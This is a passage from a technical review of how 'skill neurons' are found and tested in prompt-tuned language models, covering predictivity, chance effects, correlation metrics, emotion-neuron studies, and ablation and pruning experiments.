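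The neurons may also predict the label because they help produce the answer word. A neuron that promotes the label word "Positive" would predict the label without helping to classify the review. Wang and colleagues repeated the search with label words drawn at random from the vocabulary and compared the resulting rankings of neurons. Across five random choices of label words, the average Spearman's rank correlation over all tasks was 0.87. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

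This is much stronger evidence than the word lists. If the ranking depended mainly on neurons that promote a particular word, changing the word should have scrambled it. But the correlation covers whole rankings, including thousands of neurons that are clearly not skill neurons, so it could be high even if the top few neurons changed. Ackermann and Ohmer raise a similar problem with T5, where many neurons may be inactive on every task. These neurons always rank low, which makes any two rankings look more alike.

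### Picking the best of 4.7 million scores

In RoBERTa-base, the method looks for the best predictors of the task label among 36,864 × 127 = 4,681,728 pairs of a neuron and a prompt position. The best of so many scores tends to be too high, even if none of the pairs predicts the label, just as someone among a thousand people guessing coin tosses will have an impressive record.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. The calculation that follows is an illustration and doesn't come from Wang and colleagues. Suppose that all M pairs are useless, so each prediction is right with probability 1/2, independently of all the others. The accuracy of one pair on n development examples is then 0.5 on average, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the probability that it deviates by t or more in either direction to 2·exp(−2nt²). Both directions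 count because the score can reverse a neuron's predictions. With M pairs, the expected number of deviations that large is at most 2M·exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 1 and solving for t gives an approximate score for the best useless pair:

0.5 + 0.5 × √(2 ln(2M) / n)

For M = 4,681,728, the term 2 ln(2M) is about 32.1. With 200 development examples, the best useless pair scores about 70%, which could easily be mistaken for a real effect. With IMDB's 5,000 examples it scores 54%, and with SST-2's 13,470 it scores 52%. Luck on this scale can't produce a score of 91.6%, but it could account for a neuron further down the ranking that scores 52 or 53%. Luck is a larger problem for Tweet, which has 2,000 development examples, and fewer once the neutral tweets are left out, so the best useless pair in the positive-against-negative subtask would score above 56%.

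Averaging over five tuned prompts lowers these figures, because a useless neuron would have to score well by chance on all five. The figures stay above 50% because the score for each prompt still comes from the best of 127 positions. If the five prompts gave independent results, the best useless neuron would score roughly 63% with 200 examples and a little under 52% with 13,470.

Real neurons are not independent. Neurons in the same layer have the same input vector, and a neuron's activations at different prompt positions may rise and fall together. This reduces the effective number of independent pairs, but the formula depends only on the logarithm of M. If the 4.7 million pairs behaved like 47,000 independent ones, the figure for 200 examples would fall only from 70% to 67%. Correlation can also make averaging over the five prompts less effective. All five use the same development examples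 and the same frozen weights, so a neuron that scores well by chance under one prompt may also do so under the others.

The random network mentioned above provides a check that doesn't assume independence. Its best neurons scored 52.8% on SST-2, close to the estimate for pure luck, but a clearly higher 58.0% on IMDB. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so the activations carry some real information about the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the same thing with a fully randomised BERT and 300 IMDb sentences. Without correction for the number of tests, many of the network's averaged activations correlated with sentiment at the usual significance level, and a simple probe achieved better-than-trivial accuracy. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which the standard analysis of brain scans at the time found a response to human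 emotions in a dead salmon.

A correction for multiple tests would remove the spurious correlations in that example, but the paper warns of harder cases, where a result is well above chance but no better than a random network's. It recommends comparing results with random networks and with shuffled labels. For skill neurons, the second control would mean shuffling the development labels, scoring every neuron again and recording the best score. The activations stay the same, so the correlations between neurons remain and the model doesn't have to run again. With 20 shuffles, the probability that the real best score would beat every shuffled one by luck is 1/21, just under 5%. Wang and colleagues report no such test. It would almost certainly not change their main results, but it would show how far down the ranking neurons still score better than chance.

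Predictivity scores need the most careful interpretation on small or unusual evaluation sets. Ackermann and Ohmer also scored neurons on adversarial examples, which are texts with slight changes that cause models to misclassify them. RoBERTa's accuracy there fell to between 37% and 45%, and almost all neurons scored higher than the model. Part of this gap is automatic, because predictivity also counts reversed predictions and so cannot go below 50%, but the best neurons still beat the model on plain accuracy. However, 59% of the examples in one of these sets have the same label, so a neuron that is on one side of its baseline for every example can score 59% there without distinguishing the labels. Ackermann and Ohmer took the baselines from the ordinary dataset, which makes this more likely. They suggest that some highly predictive neurons may not be skill neurons, either because the neurons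 encode something else or because the model doesn't use them.

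## Scoring neurons when the task has no single label

Computing predictivity requires a task label for every example and works for only two labels at a time. A model that writes whole sentences has no single label to predict, and a task with a yes-or-no answer may still involve several skills. Two studies keep the tuned prompt but compare neurons with something other than the task label. Zhao and colleagues use any number they can compute for each example. *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) uses people's ratings of 27 emotions.

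### A metric in place of the label

After tuning a prompt for Qwen 1.5, Zhao and colleagues choose an auxiliary metric, which assigns a number m(x) to each validation example x. This metric can be a label for a skill, such as 1 for questions about spatial reasoning and 0 for the rest, or something the model produces, such as its loss on the example. They then record every neuron's activation at every prompt position and calculate how closely it follows the metric. Finally, a person reads the examples on which the selected neurons are most and least active and tries to work out what those examples have in common.

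The measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For neuron N at position p it is

r(N, p) = Σₓ (a(N, p, x) − ā(N, p)) (m(x) − m̄) / √( Σₓ (a(N, p, x) − ā(N, p))² · Σₓ (m(x) − m̄)² )

The sums and averages (marked by bars) are taken over examples, with the position fixed. (The paper's formula uses k for both the position and the example, so it appears to sum over positions.) The value of r is 1 if activation rises in a straight line with the metric, −1 if it falls in one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 1, 2 and 5 on four questions, and the model's losses on them are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The numerator is 3, the denominator is √14, and r is 0.80.

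The prompt comes before the answer, so even when the metric is the loss on the answer, the neuron's activation can only reflect something in the question that makes the answer easy or hard to predict.

### Spatial reasoning, metaphors and overlapping words

One experiment adapts Skill-Mix, a 2023 test in which models write text using particular language skills. GPT-4 wrote question–answer pairs that each used either spatial reasoning or a metaphor. In one pair, the question is where a ball is if it is to the right of a box and the box is on a table, and the answer is "The ball is to the right of the table". This doesn't follow, since the ball could be on the table too. With m set to 1 for spatial reasoning and 0 for metaphor, the tenth-best neuron had a correlation of 0.83. The best neuron's activations had clearly different distributions for the two skills.

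The correlation is high, but the two kinds of question are easy to tell apart. Questions about balls and boxes probably use different words from questions that call for metaphors, so a neuron that reacts to the topic could score as well as one that takes part in spatial reasoning. The paper doesn't include pairs of questions about the same objects, which would have been a useful control.

HANS, a 2019 dataset, is a harder test because all its examples belong to the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It targets shortcuts that models use for this task. One shortcut, lexical overlap, is to assume that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the first one. For example, a model using this shortcut would wrongly infer "The judge followed the lawyer" from "The judge was followed by the lawyer". Zhao and colleagues set m to 1 for examples in the lexical-overlap category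 and 0 for examples of the two other shortcuts. The top ten neurons had correlations of 0.43 or more. The selected neurons' activations also differed between the two other categories, although m was 0 for both.

A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variance. A bigger problem is that m records each example's category rather than whether the model took the shortcut. A neuron that responds to sentence structure could have the same correlation even if the model reasoned correctly every time. One could study the shortcut itself by correlating activations with the model's errors on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

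Zhao and colleagues also argue that skill neurons are sparse, because only a small subset has a correlation above 0.43. But they set that threshold at the tenth-highest score, so ten neurons would reach it whatever the distribution. The histogram is better evidence, since it shows most neurons clustered at low correlations. The paper doesn't give the number of validation examples. If there were only about 200, choosing the best of millions of neuron–position pairs could produce correlations near 0.4 by chance.

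### The last digit of 56510 × 52373

The arithmetic experiment uses no skill label. The questions are multiple-choice problems from BigBench, a large collection of language-model tests, and m is the model's loss on each question. The tenth-best neuron had a correlation of 0.93. The researchers read the ten questions on which their selected neuron had the lowest activation. All ten were multiplications in which the last digit was enough to identify the right choice.

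Their example asks for 56510 times 52373. Any whole number can be written as ten times something plus its last digit, and

(10a + b)(10c + d) = 10(10ac + ad + bc) + bd

The first term on the right ends in 0, so the product has the same last digit as bd. Here b is 0 and d is 3, so the product must end in 0. The paper prints three of the choices: 16619555, 204563610029 and 2959598230. Only 2959598230 ends in 0, and it is the exact product.

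However, a rough estimate would also identify the correct product among these three options. The product is close to 57,000 × 52,000, or about 3 billion, while the other two options are about 17 million and 205 billion. A model could answer this question just as easily by estimating the size of the answer as by checking the last digit.

To test their interpretation, Zhao and colleagues plotted the neuron's activations separately for questions with and without the last-digit shortcut, and the two distributions were clearly different. They don't say whether the group without the shortcut contained only multiplications. If it included additions, a neuron that distinguishes multiplication from addition could produce a similar plot. The 0.93 correlation with the loss is also so high that it may mostly reflect something simple, such as one kind of question being much easier than the others.

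The method is still useful for generating hypotheses. Nobody had labelled the questions by last digit, but sorting them by one neuron's activation made the pattern visible. Someone could test it by changing the wrong choices so that several end in the same digit as the correct one, then checking whether the loss goes up. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this or any other causal test on the three tasks. They also note that the method depends on how well the prompt was tuned.

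### Correlation and predictivity can disagree

Zhao and colleagues call their method "a strict generalization" of the one in Wang and colleagues, because coding one class as 0 and the other as 1 selects neurons whose activations predict the class. This is roughly true, but a strict generalization should reproduce the original ranking with this coding, and their method doesn't always do so.

With a 0/1 metric, the correlation simplifies to

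r = √(q(1 − q)) · (a₁ − a₀) / s

where q is the share of examples coded 1, a₁ and a₀ are the average activations for the two classes, and s is the standard deviation over all examples. So r measures the gap between the averages relative to the overall spread. Predictivity counts how many examples are on the correct side of the baseline and ignores how far away they are.

Two invented neurons and eight reviews are enough to make the rankings disagree. The baseline here is each neuron's average over the eight reviews.

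| | Activations, negative reviews | Activations, positive reviews | Baseline | Predictivity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron C | 1, 9, 9, 9 | 11, 11, 11, 19 | 10 | 100% | 0.65 |
| Neuron D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 8, 8 | 3 | 88% | 0.77 |

Neuron C classifies every review correctly, so it ranks first by predictivity. However, its two extreme activations increase its spread and lower its Pearson correlation. Neuron D ranks first by Pearson's coefficient even though it misclassifies one positive review, because its other activations are tightly grouped.

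The two scores would agree if the researcher first replaced each activation with 1 if it was above the baseline and 0 otherwise, and if both the labels and the new values were evenly split. Accuracy would then be (1 + r)/2. Without that step, the methods are related, but neither is a special case of the other. Unlike predictivity, correlation also works with metrics such as a loss, but three unordered classes are still a problem. Coding entailment, neutral and contradiction as 0, 1 and 2 would assume that neutral lies exactly halfway between the others, so a researcher still has to compare one class with the rest, as Zhao and colleagues did for HANS.

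### Neurons that fall when the metric rises

The order of two steps in the paper's formula causes a different problem. Each neuron has one correlation for each of the 20 prompt positions. Zhao and colleagues keep the highest of these, with its sign, and only then rank neurons by absolute value. A neuron whose correlations range from −0.9 to 0.1 gets a score of 0.1 and drops out. If its correlations are −0.9 at one position and −0.2 at the other 19, its score is −0.2. Negative correlations can give a neuron a high rank only if they are strong at all 20 positions.

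As written, the method misses neurons with negative correlations, and the absolute value in the last step does little to help. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. If the researchers had coded metaphor as 1 and spatial reasoning as 0, every correlation would have changed sign, and the rule could have selected different neurons from the same activations. Predictivity avoids this because it takes the better direction at each position before choosing a position. Ranking neurons by the largest value of |r(N, p)| would fix the problem in the same way. Zhao and colleagues may have done this in their code, in which case only the formula is wrong.

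*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) criticizes recent methods for seeking only neurons that support a task. But a negative correlation doesn't by itself mean that a neuron hinders the task, because gated neurons like Qwen's can also contribute through negative activations.

### Twenty-seven prompts for twenty-seven emotions

A debate in psychology led Li and colleagues (not the Li who compared a trained prefix with probes) to use soft prompts. One view is that emotion categories come from bodily and sensory experience and words only label them afterwards; another is that language helps form the categories. A model trained only on text has no body, so any knowledge of emotions it has must come from language.

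The researchers used RoBERTa, with the same 36,864 neurons that Wang and colleagues studied. Their dataset was GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 English Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with 27 emotions. They turned it into 27 tasks, one for each emotion. In the remorse task, the model had to fill the blank with "yes" or "no" depending on whether a comment expressed remorse. For each task, they tuned a soft prompt of 100 vectors 12 times from different seeds, making 324 prompts in all.

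Average accuracy ranged from 68.04% for realization to 96.43% for gratitude, and it correlated with agreement among the human raters (.797). The paper doesn't state the proportion of "yes" and "no" answers in the test sets. Most of the emotions are uncommon in the data, so if the test sets kept the natural proportions, answering "no" every time would usually beat the tuned prompts. The scores make more sense if the sets were balanced, in which case guessing would score 50%.

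The researchers also asked people to rate each emotion on 14 attributes. Two describe how the emotion feels: valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how stirring it is). Six measure how similar it is to standard facial expressions, such as a fearful or a disgusted face. The other six describe the events that cause it, such as whether they are fair, expected or under the person's control.

### Comparing distances instead of values

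A neuron's activation and a rating of pleasantness have different units. Representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, avoids this problem by testing whether emotions that are far apart in one measure are also far apart in the other.

In an example with invented ratings, joy has a valence of 8, sadness 2 and fear 3, and their arousal ratings are 5, 4 and 8. Neuron 1 has activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6 for the joy, sadness and fear prompts, and neuron 2 has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The distance between two emotions is the absolute difference between their values.

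| Pair | Valence | Arousal | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy and sadness | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Joy and fear | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sadness and fear | 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The next step uses Kendall's tau to compare the order of the distances in two columns. Three rows give three pairs to compare. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both columns minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Neuron 1's distances are in the same order as the valence distances and the opposite order to the arousal distances, so its tau is 3/3 = 1 for valence and −3/3 = −1 for arousal. Neuron 2 has a tau of −1 for valence and 1 for arousal, which makes it an arousal neuron in this example.

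Neuron 1 is most active for the least pleasant emotion, but it still matches valence perfectly because reversing a scale doesn't change the distances between its points. The analysis therefore keeps neurons like this one, which Zhao and colleagues' signed maximum tends to exclude.

The 27 emotions form 351 pairs, so each neuron and each attribute has 351 distances. Li and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the 12 seeds, calculated tau for every combination of neuron and attribute, and ranked the neurons separately for each attribute. All 14 attributes were significantly related to some neurons, and these neurons appeared in every layer. Different attributes tended to have different top-ranked neurons.

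The ranking is more informative than the significance tests. The 351 distances come from only 27 emotions, and each emotion contributes to 26 of them, so they aren't independent. The researchers corrected for the number of tests but skipped resampling for the neurons because it would have taken too much computation.

### A prompt with no comment attached

To get these activations, Li and colleagues followed Su and colleagues in giving the model only the blank, the tuned prompt and a start-of-sentence marker, without a Reddit comment. A neuron's activation can therefore vary only from prompt to prompt.

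Predictivity and the correlations of Zhao and colleagues compare examples within a task, whereas Li and colleagues compare 27 tasks with each other. In Li and colleagues' analysis, a neuron can match valence because its activation differs between the joy prompt and the grief prompt, even if it has the same activation for a cheerful comment and a miserable one. The neuron may therefore reflect which emotion the model has to detect rather than whether a comment expresses it.

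Leaving out the comments prevents their words from affecting the activations directly, but the prompts were trained on those comments and the labels human raters gave them. If people label similar comments as fear and nervousness, the two prompts may produce similar activations because their training data is similar. Some of the human-like structure could therefore come from the labels instead of RoBERTa's pretraining. Tuning the same 27 prompts on a randomly initialised RoBERTa would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

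The two groups also measured activations at different points. Li and colleagues recorded the input to the function f, according to their supplement, while Wang and colleagues used its output. RoBERTa's f turns strongly negative inputs into values close to zero. Two prompts that give a neuron −3 and −6 before f therefore look far apart in the distance table, even though the neuron adds almost nothing to the output in either case.

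### Switching off 4,000 neurons

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, this team tested whether the selected neurons matter. They put the Reddit comments back, set the top-ranked neurons for one attribute to zero, and measured accuracy on all 27 tasks. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero. They repeated this for every attribute and seed, using seven group sizes from 1,500 to 6,000 neurons.

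Accuracy fell further with the attribute neurons than with the random ones, and the difference was largest at 4,000 neurons, about 11% of the model's total. Twelve of the 14 attributes had a significant effect for at least some group sizes. The exceptions were similarity to a disgusted face and whether the causes of the emotion related to oneself. So although the researchers chose the neurons without any comments present, many of them affect how the model classifies comments.

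It is less clear that the selected neurons affect emotion in particular. All 27 tasks are about emotions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same ablation would damage topic classification, for example, just as much. The random neurons also weren't matched to the selected ones by layer or typical activation, and a difference in either could change how much damage zeroing does.

Li and colleagues tested whether the accuracy drops for 27 emotions formed separate clumps, as they might if losing neurons related to a fearful face hurt fear and nervousness more than gratitude. They found no separate clumps, with a lowest p-value of .127, and suggest that one mechanism serves all the emotions. However, general damage to the model would produce much the same result, and 27 values give this test little power.

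Finally, the researchers compared the model with people. Sixty-one participants judged how similar the emotions were to each other, and the researchers used the same distance analysis to estimate how much each of the 14 attributes counted in those judgments. For each of the 27 tasks, they correlated these weights with the accuracy drops from the 14 ablations. The average correlation was .473 with 4,000 neurons switched off, so switching off an attribute's neurons tended to reduce accuracy more when that attribute counted for more in people's judgments.

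The paper gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ for this correlation, which is far too low because the calculation treats the 27 tasks as independent samples when they all use the same 14 human weights. A single correlation of .473 across 14 points would have a two-sided p-value of about .09. Averaging the drops over tasks first might give a somewhat higher correlation by removing noise. However, 4,000 was the group size with the strongest correlation out of seven, so the reported figure may be inflated. The result is suggestive, but more attributes would be needed to settle it.

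### Emotion research in 2026

As of October 2026, no one seems to have repeated either study on a newer model. Researchers have continued to study emotion inside language models with other methods, and some of their results are relevant to the prompt-only measurements.

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, also used GoEmotions, but included the comments in the input. They gave seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters 36,308 comments, each with a written instruction to identify the emotion, and recorded the whole vector at the last input position. When they grouped these vectors without using the labels, the clearest division in every model was into two groups that largely separated positive from negative emotions. A linear probe could still recover much of the information about finer distinctions.

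This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose ranking produces a top 4,000 for every attribute, however strong or weak. But it suggests that valence could dominate if someone repeated their analysis with comments in the input. In an exploratory comparison on the smallest model, Iyer and colleagues found that the last position after an instruction matched the emotion labels better than the other options they tried, which included raw text and pooling over tokens. Skill-neuron researchers read activations at prompt positions for a similar reason.

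Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, selected neurons for individual emotions in three models that process sound. Deactivating the neurons for one emotion harmed recognition of that emotion but had little effect on recognition of the others. Li and colleagues saw no such pattern in their ablations. This may be because they selected neurons by attributes that many emotions share, though the models and the kind of input also differ.

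In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that traditional masking, which switches neurons off, has counterintuitive effects that make it unreliable for checking what a neuron does. They propose weakening neurons adaptively instead. A list of emotion neurons from English text also may not hold for other languages. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from multilingual text encoders that neurons correlated with emotion in one language often fail to generalise to others.

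## Testing whether the model relies on the neurons found

To test whether the model uses a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and see whether the model's answers get worse, because predictivity can't show this. The result depends on how they change the activation and which other neurons they use for comparison.

### Information the model contains but doesn't use

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compares three ways of ranking neurons by how much they reveal about grammatical attributes such as number and tense. The experiments mainly used a multilingual version of BERT, and the paper uses "neuron" for one of the 768 entries of a word's vector. Two rankings came from probes. The third used no probe. For an attribute with two values, it ranked neurons by the difference between their average activations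 for those values.

One of the two pitfalls the paper describes is the common practice of judging a neuron ranking by training a probe on its top neurons. This confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. In some of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one probe did better with the bottom neurons of a ranking than another probe did with the top neurons of its own ranking. Predictivity largely avoids this problem because it applies a fixed threshold rule and, on two-label tasks, trains no classifier.

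Ranking neurons by predictivity still risks assuming that the model uses whatever information a neuron contains. Antverg and Belinkov changed the top neurons from each ranking and found that the model made more use of those from the probe-free ranking, although that ranking hadn't done best in the probing tests. One likely reason is that the probe-free ranking favors neurons with large differences in average activation, and larger changes in activation have more effect on later layers. Predictivity ignores the size of the difference, so a neuron whose activation is always 0.100 for negative reviews and 0.101 for positive ones gets a perfect score, though it would need enormous outgoing weights to influence the answer.

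### Adding noise in order of predictivity

To test whether RoBERTa-base relies on the predictive neurons, Wang and colleagues added normally distributed noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, to its activations. They started with the most predictive neurons and worked down the ranking, measuring accuracy as the share of noisy neurons grew, then repeated the process in random order. Accuracy fell faster on all seven tasks when they started with the most predictive neurons.

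This kind of noise leaves a neuron's average contribution roughly unchanged but blurs the differences between inputs. Suppose a neuron's activations for the two classes are 0.2 apart and don't otherwise vary. A threshold halfway between them classifies every input correctly without the noise and 84% of inputs correctly with it. If the gap is 0.02, accuracy with the noise falls to 54%, which is close to guessing. If the gap is 2, the noise makes practically no difference. So the same noise can erase one neuron's information and leave another's intact. It can also do damage unrelated to the label, because the model multiplies the noise by the neuron's outgoing weights and passes the result on.

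To reduce each experiment to one number, Wang and colleagues took the area between the two accuracy curves. For neurons ranked on a source task S and accuracy measured on an evaluation task E, the importance is

I(S, E) = ∫ [A_random(k) − A_S(k)] dk

where k is the share of neurons with noise and each A is the accuracy on E at that share. For example, suppose that at shares of 0, 10, 20 and 30%, accuracy is 70, 68, 66 and 64% in random order and 70, 60, 50 and 45% in order of predictivity. The gaps are 0, 8, 16 and 19 points. Joining them with straight lines gives an area of 0.4 + 1.2 + 1.75 = 3.35.

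### Neurons from similar tasks

The most convincing results come from finding the top neurons on one task and testing them on another. On Tweet, the three-way sentiment task, accuracy fell much more when Wang and colleagues added noise to the top neurons for SST-2 or IMDB than when they added it to the top neurons for inference or topic tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, neurons from a task of the same type were clearly more important than neurons from a task of a different type.

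The top neurons for another task are a better comparison than random neurons because their distribution across layers should be more similar. Highly predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers, while random ones come from every layer, so part of the gap between them could be due to the layer. The label words don't explain the pattern either. All five two-label tasks used "Positive" and "Negative", even for telling business news from sport, so damaging neurons that merely help produce those words should have hurt all five about equally.

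The two topic tasks are less informative because both amount to distinguishing business from sport and may share a lot of vocabulary. Tweets and film reviews have less in common apart from sentiment.

For each evaluation task, Wang and colleagues converted the areas into z-scores, the number of standard deviations each source task is above or below the average. The z-scores show which neurons matter most, but not by how much. For example, areas of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 produce the same z-scores as areas of 1, 5 and 9. The accuracy curves are therefore better evidence that the differences are large.

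Spearman's correlation between two tasks' neuron predictivity rankings, averaged over RoBERTa's 12 layers, was higher when the tasks were of the same type, and the rankings were more task-specific in the higher layers. Adding noise to the skill neurons also lowered the performance of models adapted by two other methods that leave neuron weights fixed.

### Predicting when a prompt will transfer

If tasks of the same type rely on some of the same neurons, a prompt tuned for one should often work for another. Su and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks of six types. They used each tuned prompt unchanged on the other tasks and divided its score by that of the prompt tuned for the target task. Prompts generally worked well on tasks of the same type, sometimes better than the target's own prompt when the source task had more data. On tasks of other types, they often did no better than random vectors.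 In T5-XXL, however, prompts for question answering and summarisation worked to some extent on sentiment tasks.

Transfer was better between prompts that activated more of the same neurons, though this relationship weakened in larger models. The overlap was also more task-specific in the upper layers, as were the predictivity rankings.

Wang and colleagues improved the measure by counting only the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task, which raised the average Spearman correlation between overlap and transfer from 0.53 to 0.71. This might help by excluding neurons that respond to any prompt. As a simplified example, take overlap to be the share of active neurons that two prompts have in common, and suppose every prompt activates 100 neurons, 80 of which respond to any prompt. Two unrelated tasks share only those 80, so their overlap is 80%. Two related tasks also share half of the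 other 20, so their overlap is 90%. Without the 80 general neurons, the overlaps are 0% and 50%.

The improvement was measured on only seven tasks in one model, and the paper reports no margin of error and no results for cutoffs other than 20%. The result also involves no intervention, so it can't establish that shared neurons cause prompts to transfer. Similar training data may explain both the shared neurons and the transfer.

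### Keeping only 2% of the neurons

Besides using noise to test whether losing the skill neurons hurts the model, researchers can use pruning to test whether it can do without the others. In the top nine layers of RoBERTa-base, Wang and colleagues kept the 2% of neurons that ranked highest for a task (roughly 550 of 27,648) and fixed each of the others at its baseline activation.

A neuron with a fixed activation adds the same vector to the output whatever the text is, so it doesn't need to be computed each time. If the fixed value for neuron *i* is cᵢ and its outgoing row is Vᵢ, the layer's constant absorbs the contributions of all the fixed neurons:

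b₂′ = b₂ + Σᵢ cᵢVᵢ

This reduced the model to 66.6% of its original parameters and made it 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on a CPU. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 89.3 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| Tweet | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 70.0 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.0 |

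The losses are small for such drastic pruning, although accuracy on MNLI falls by almost 7 points. But Wang and colleagues tuned the prompt on the pruned model, so training could adapt it to the remaining neurons. The results show that a prompt can perform well with the surviving 2% of neurons and the untouched bottom three layers, but not that the full model relied on that 2%. A direct test would keep the original prompt, prune the model and measure accuracy without further training.

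There is also no comparison with a random 2%. This matters because a plausible way of scoring neurons can do worse than chance, as Yang, Moon and colleagues (2024) found in *Skeleton*. Their method tunes a prompt, scores neurons by multiplying activation by gradient, removes the low scorers and tunes the prompt again. When they pruned half the neurons in BERT-base, this score beat random selection, but activation alone and gradient alone did worse than random selection. So the choice of neurons can still matter after the prompt is retuned.

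High pruning rates can also be misleading if the model hasn't learned the task. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, *Skeleton* pruned 65% of BERT-base and reports 68.1% accuracy, slightly above the full model's 67.1%. However, Su and colleagues got 67.0% on MRPC from T5-XXL with random, untrained prompts. It therefore seems that a model can score in the high sixties without any skill at the task, and that the full model had little skill for pruning to remove.

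### Replication in RoBERTa and T5

Ackermann and Ohmer repeated the reliance test in RoBERTa-base and the encoder of T5-base, using eight datasets and five tuned prompts for each. Instead of adding noise, they suppressed neurons by setting their activations to zero. T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have been a much milder test for T5.

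In both models, suppressing the most predictive 1% to 15% of neurons reduced accuracy much more than suppressing an equal number of random ones. Neuron rankings were again more similar for tasks of the same type. The main finding therefore holds under a different intervention and in a second architecture.

Suppression did less damage to T5 than to RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that T5 may encode more redundant information.

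The comparison with random neurons is weaker in T5 because, as they also point out, many of its neurons are inactive on any given input, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. A predictive neuron can't always be inactive, since its activation has to vary with the label, so some of the gap in T5 may come from comparing active neurons with inactive ones. A fairer control would use neurons that are just as active but predict the label badly.

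### When the text is adversarial

Ackermann and Ohmer also studied how these neurons respond to misleading input. They used AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark of ordinary test examples altered with 14 methods, including typos, synonyms and distracting text. They reused the prompts tuned on the ordinary datasets, without further tuning. Accuracies are in percent.

| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
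|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| QNLI | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

T5 looks more robust on two of the three tasks, QNLI and QQP, but it clearly beats chance only on QNLI, which has balanced labels. In the adversarial version of QQP, another paraphrase task, 59% of the examples have the same label, so always giving that label would score at least as well as T5.

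Almost every neuron in both models predicted the adversarial labels better than the model itself did, and the scoring method explains only part of that, as noted earlier. This is an extreme case of the gap Antverg and Belinkov warned about, between the information neurons encode and the information the model uses.

Ackermann and Ohmer then compared how neurons ranked by predictivity on ordinary and adversarial versions of the same task. The rankings agreed well in T5, with Spearman correlations between 0.57 and 0.84, but were almost unrelated in RoBERTa (−0.01 to 0.07). T5's inactive neurons inflate all its correlations, but the contrast remained after the researchers normalised the values.

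The suppression results were similar. In T5, disabling the neurons found on ordinary QQP or QNLI lowered accuracy on the adversarial version more than disabling random neurons did, and vice versa. In RoBERTa, disabling the neurons found on one version lowered accuracy on the other no more than disabling random neurons did, and sometimes less. Ackermann and Ohmer conclude that robustness may depend on a model's ability to keep activating the relevant skill neurons.

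The evidence for that link is weak. AdvGLUE uses attacks built against models based on BERT and RoBERTa, so its examples were designed to fool models similar to RoBERTa, but not models similar to T5. This could explain the difference in accuracy even if the two models use their neurons in the same way. A fair comparison would need a matching set of attacks built against T5.

RoBERTa's near-zero correlations also have a simpler explanation. On ordinary QNLI, a neuron that exactly follows the model's answers would agree with the label about 90% of the time and rank near the top. On the adversarial version, the model is right 45% of the time, so the same neuron would have a predictivity of only 55% and no longer stand out. The ranking would change completely even if RoBERTa relied on the same neurons and the attack misled it through them. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that attacks may work by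 altering the activations of skill neurons. One could test this by scoring neurons against the model's own answers instead of the correct labels.

Suppressing neurons can't show whether RoBERTa relies on them for the adversarial data, because its accuracy there is already below 50%, and damage that pushed it towards guessing would raise its score. T5's results on SST-2 also fit the proposed link poorly. Its neuron rankings correlated at 0.57 or more on all three tasks, yet it scored the same as RoBERTa on SST-2.

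### What setting a neuron to zero changes

Three papers from 2026 examine ablation itself, mostly in newer models and without soft prompts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. On ten new questions, setting the same 12 neurons to zero reduced the preference by 24%.

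This group meets the standards of the skill-neuron studies, but when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the preference barely changed. The neurons were nearly constant, with a typical magnitude of about 2.5 and a typical deviation of 0.12 between questions. Setting them to zero had removed a constant the model relied on, rather than information about a particular city.

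A skill neuron's activation has to vary with the label, but the variation can be small. Suppose the activation is 2.4 for negative reviews and 2.6 for positive ones. The neuron's predictivity is perfect, yet replacing its value on a positive review with its value on a negative one changes the activation by only 0.2. Setting it to zero changes it by about 2.5, and most of the resulting damage may have nothing to do with sentiment.

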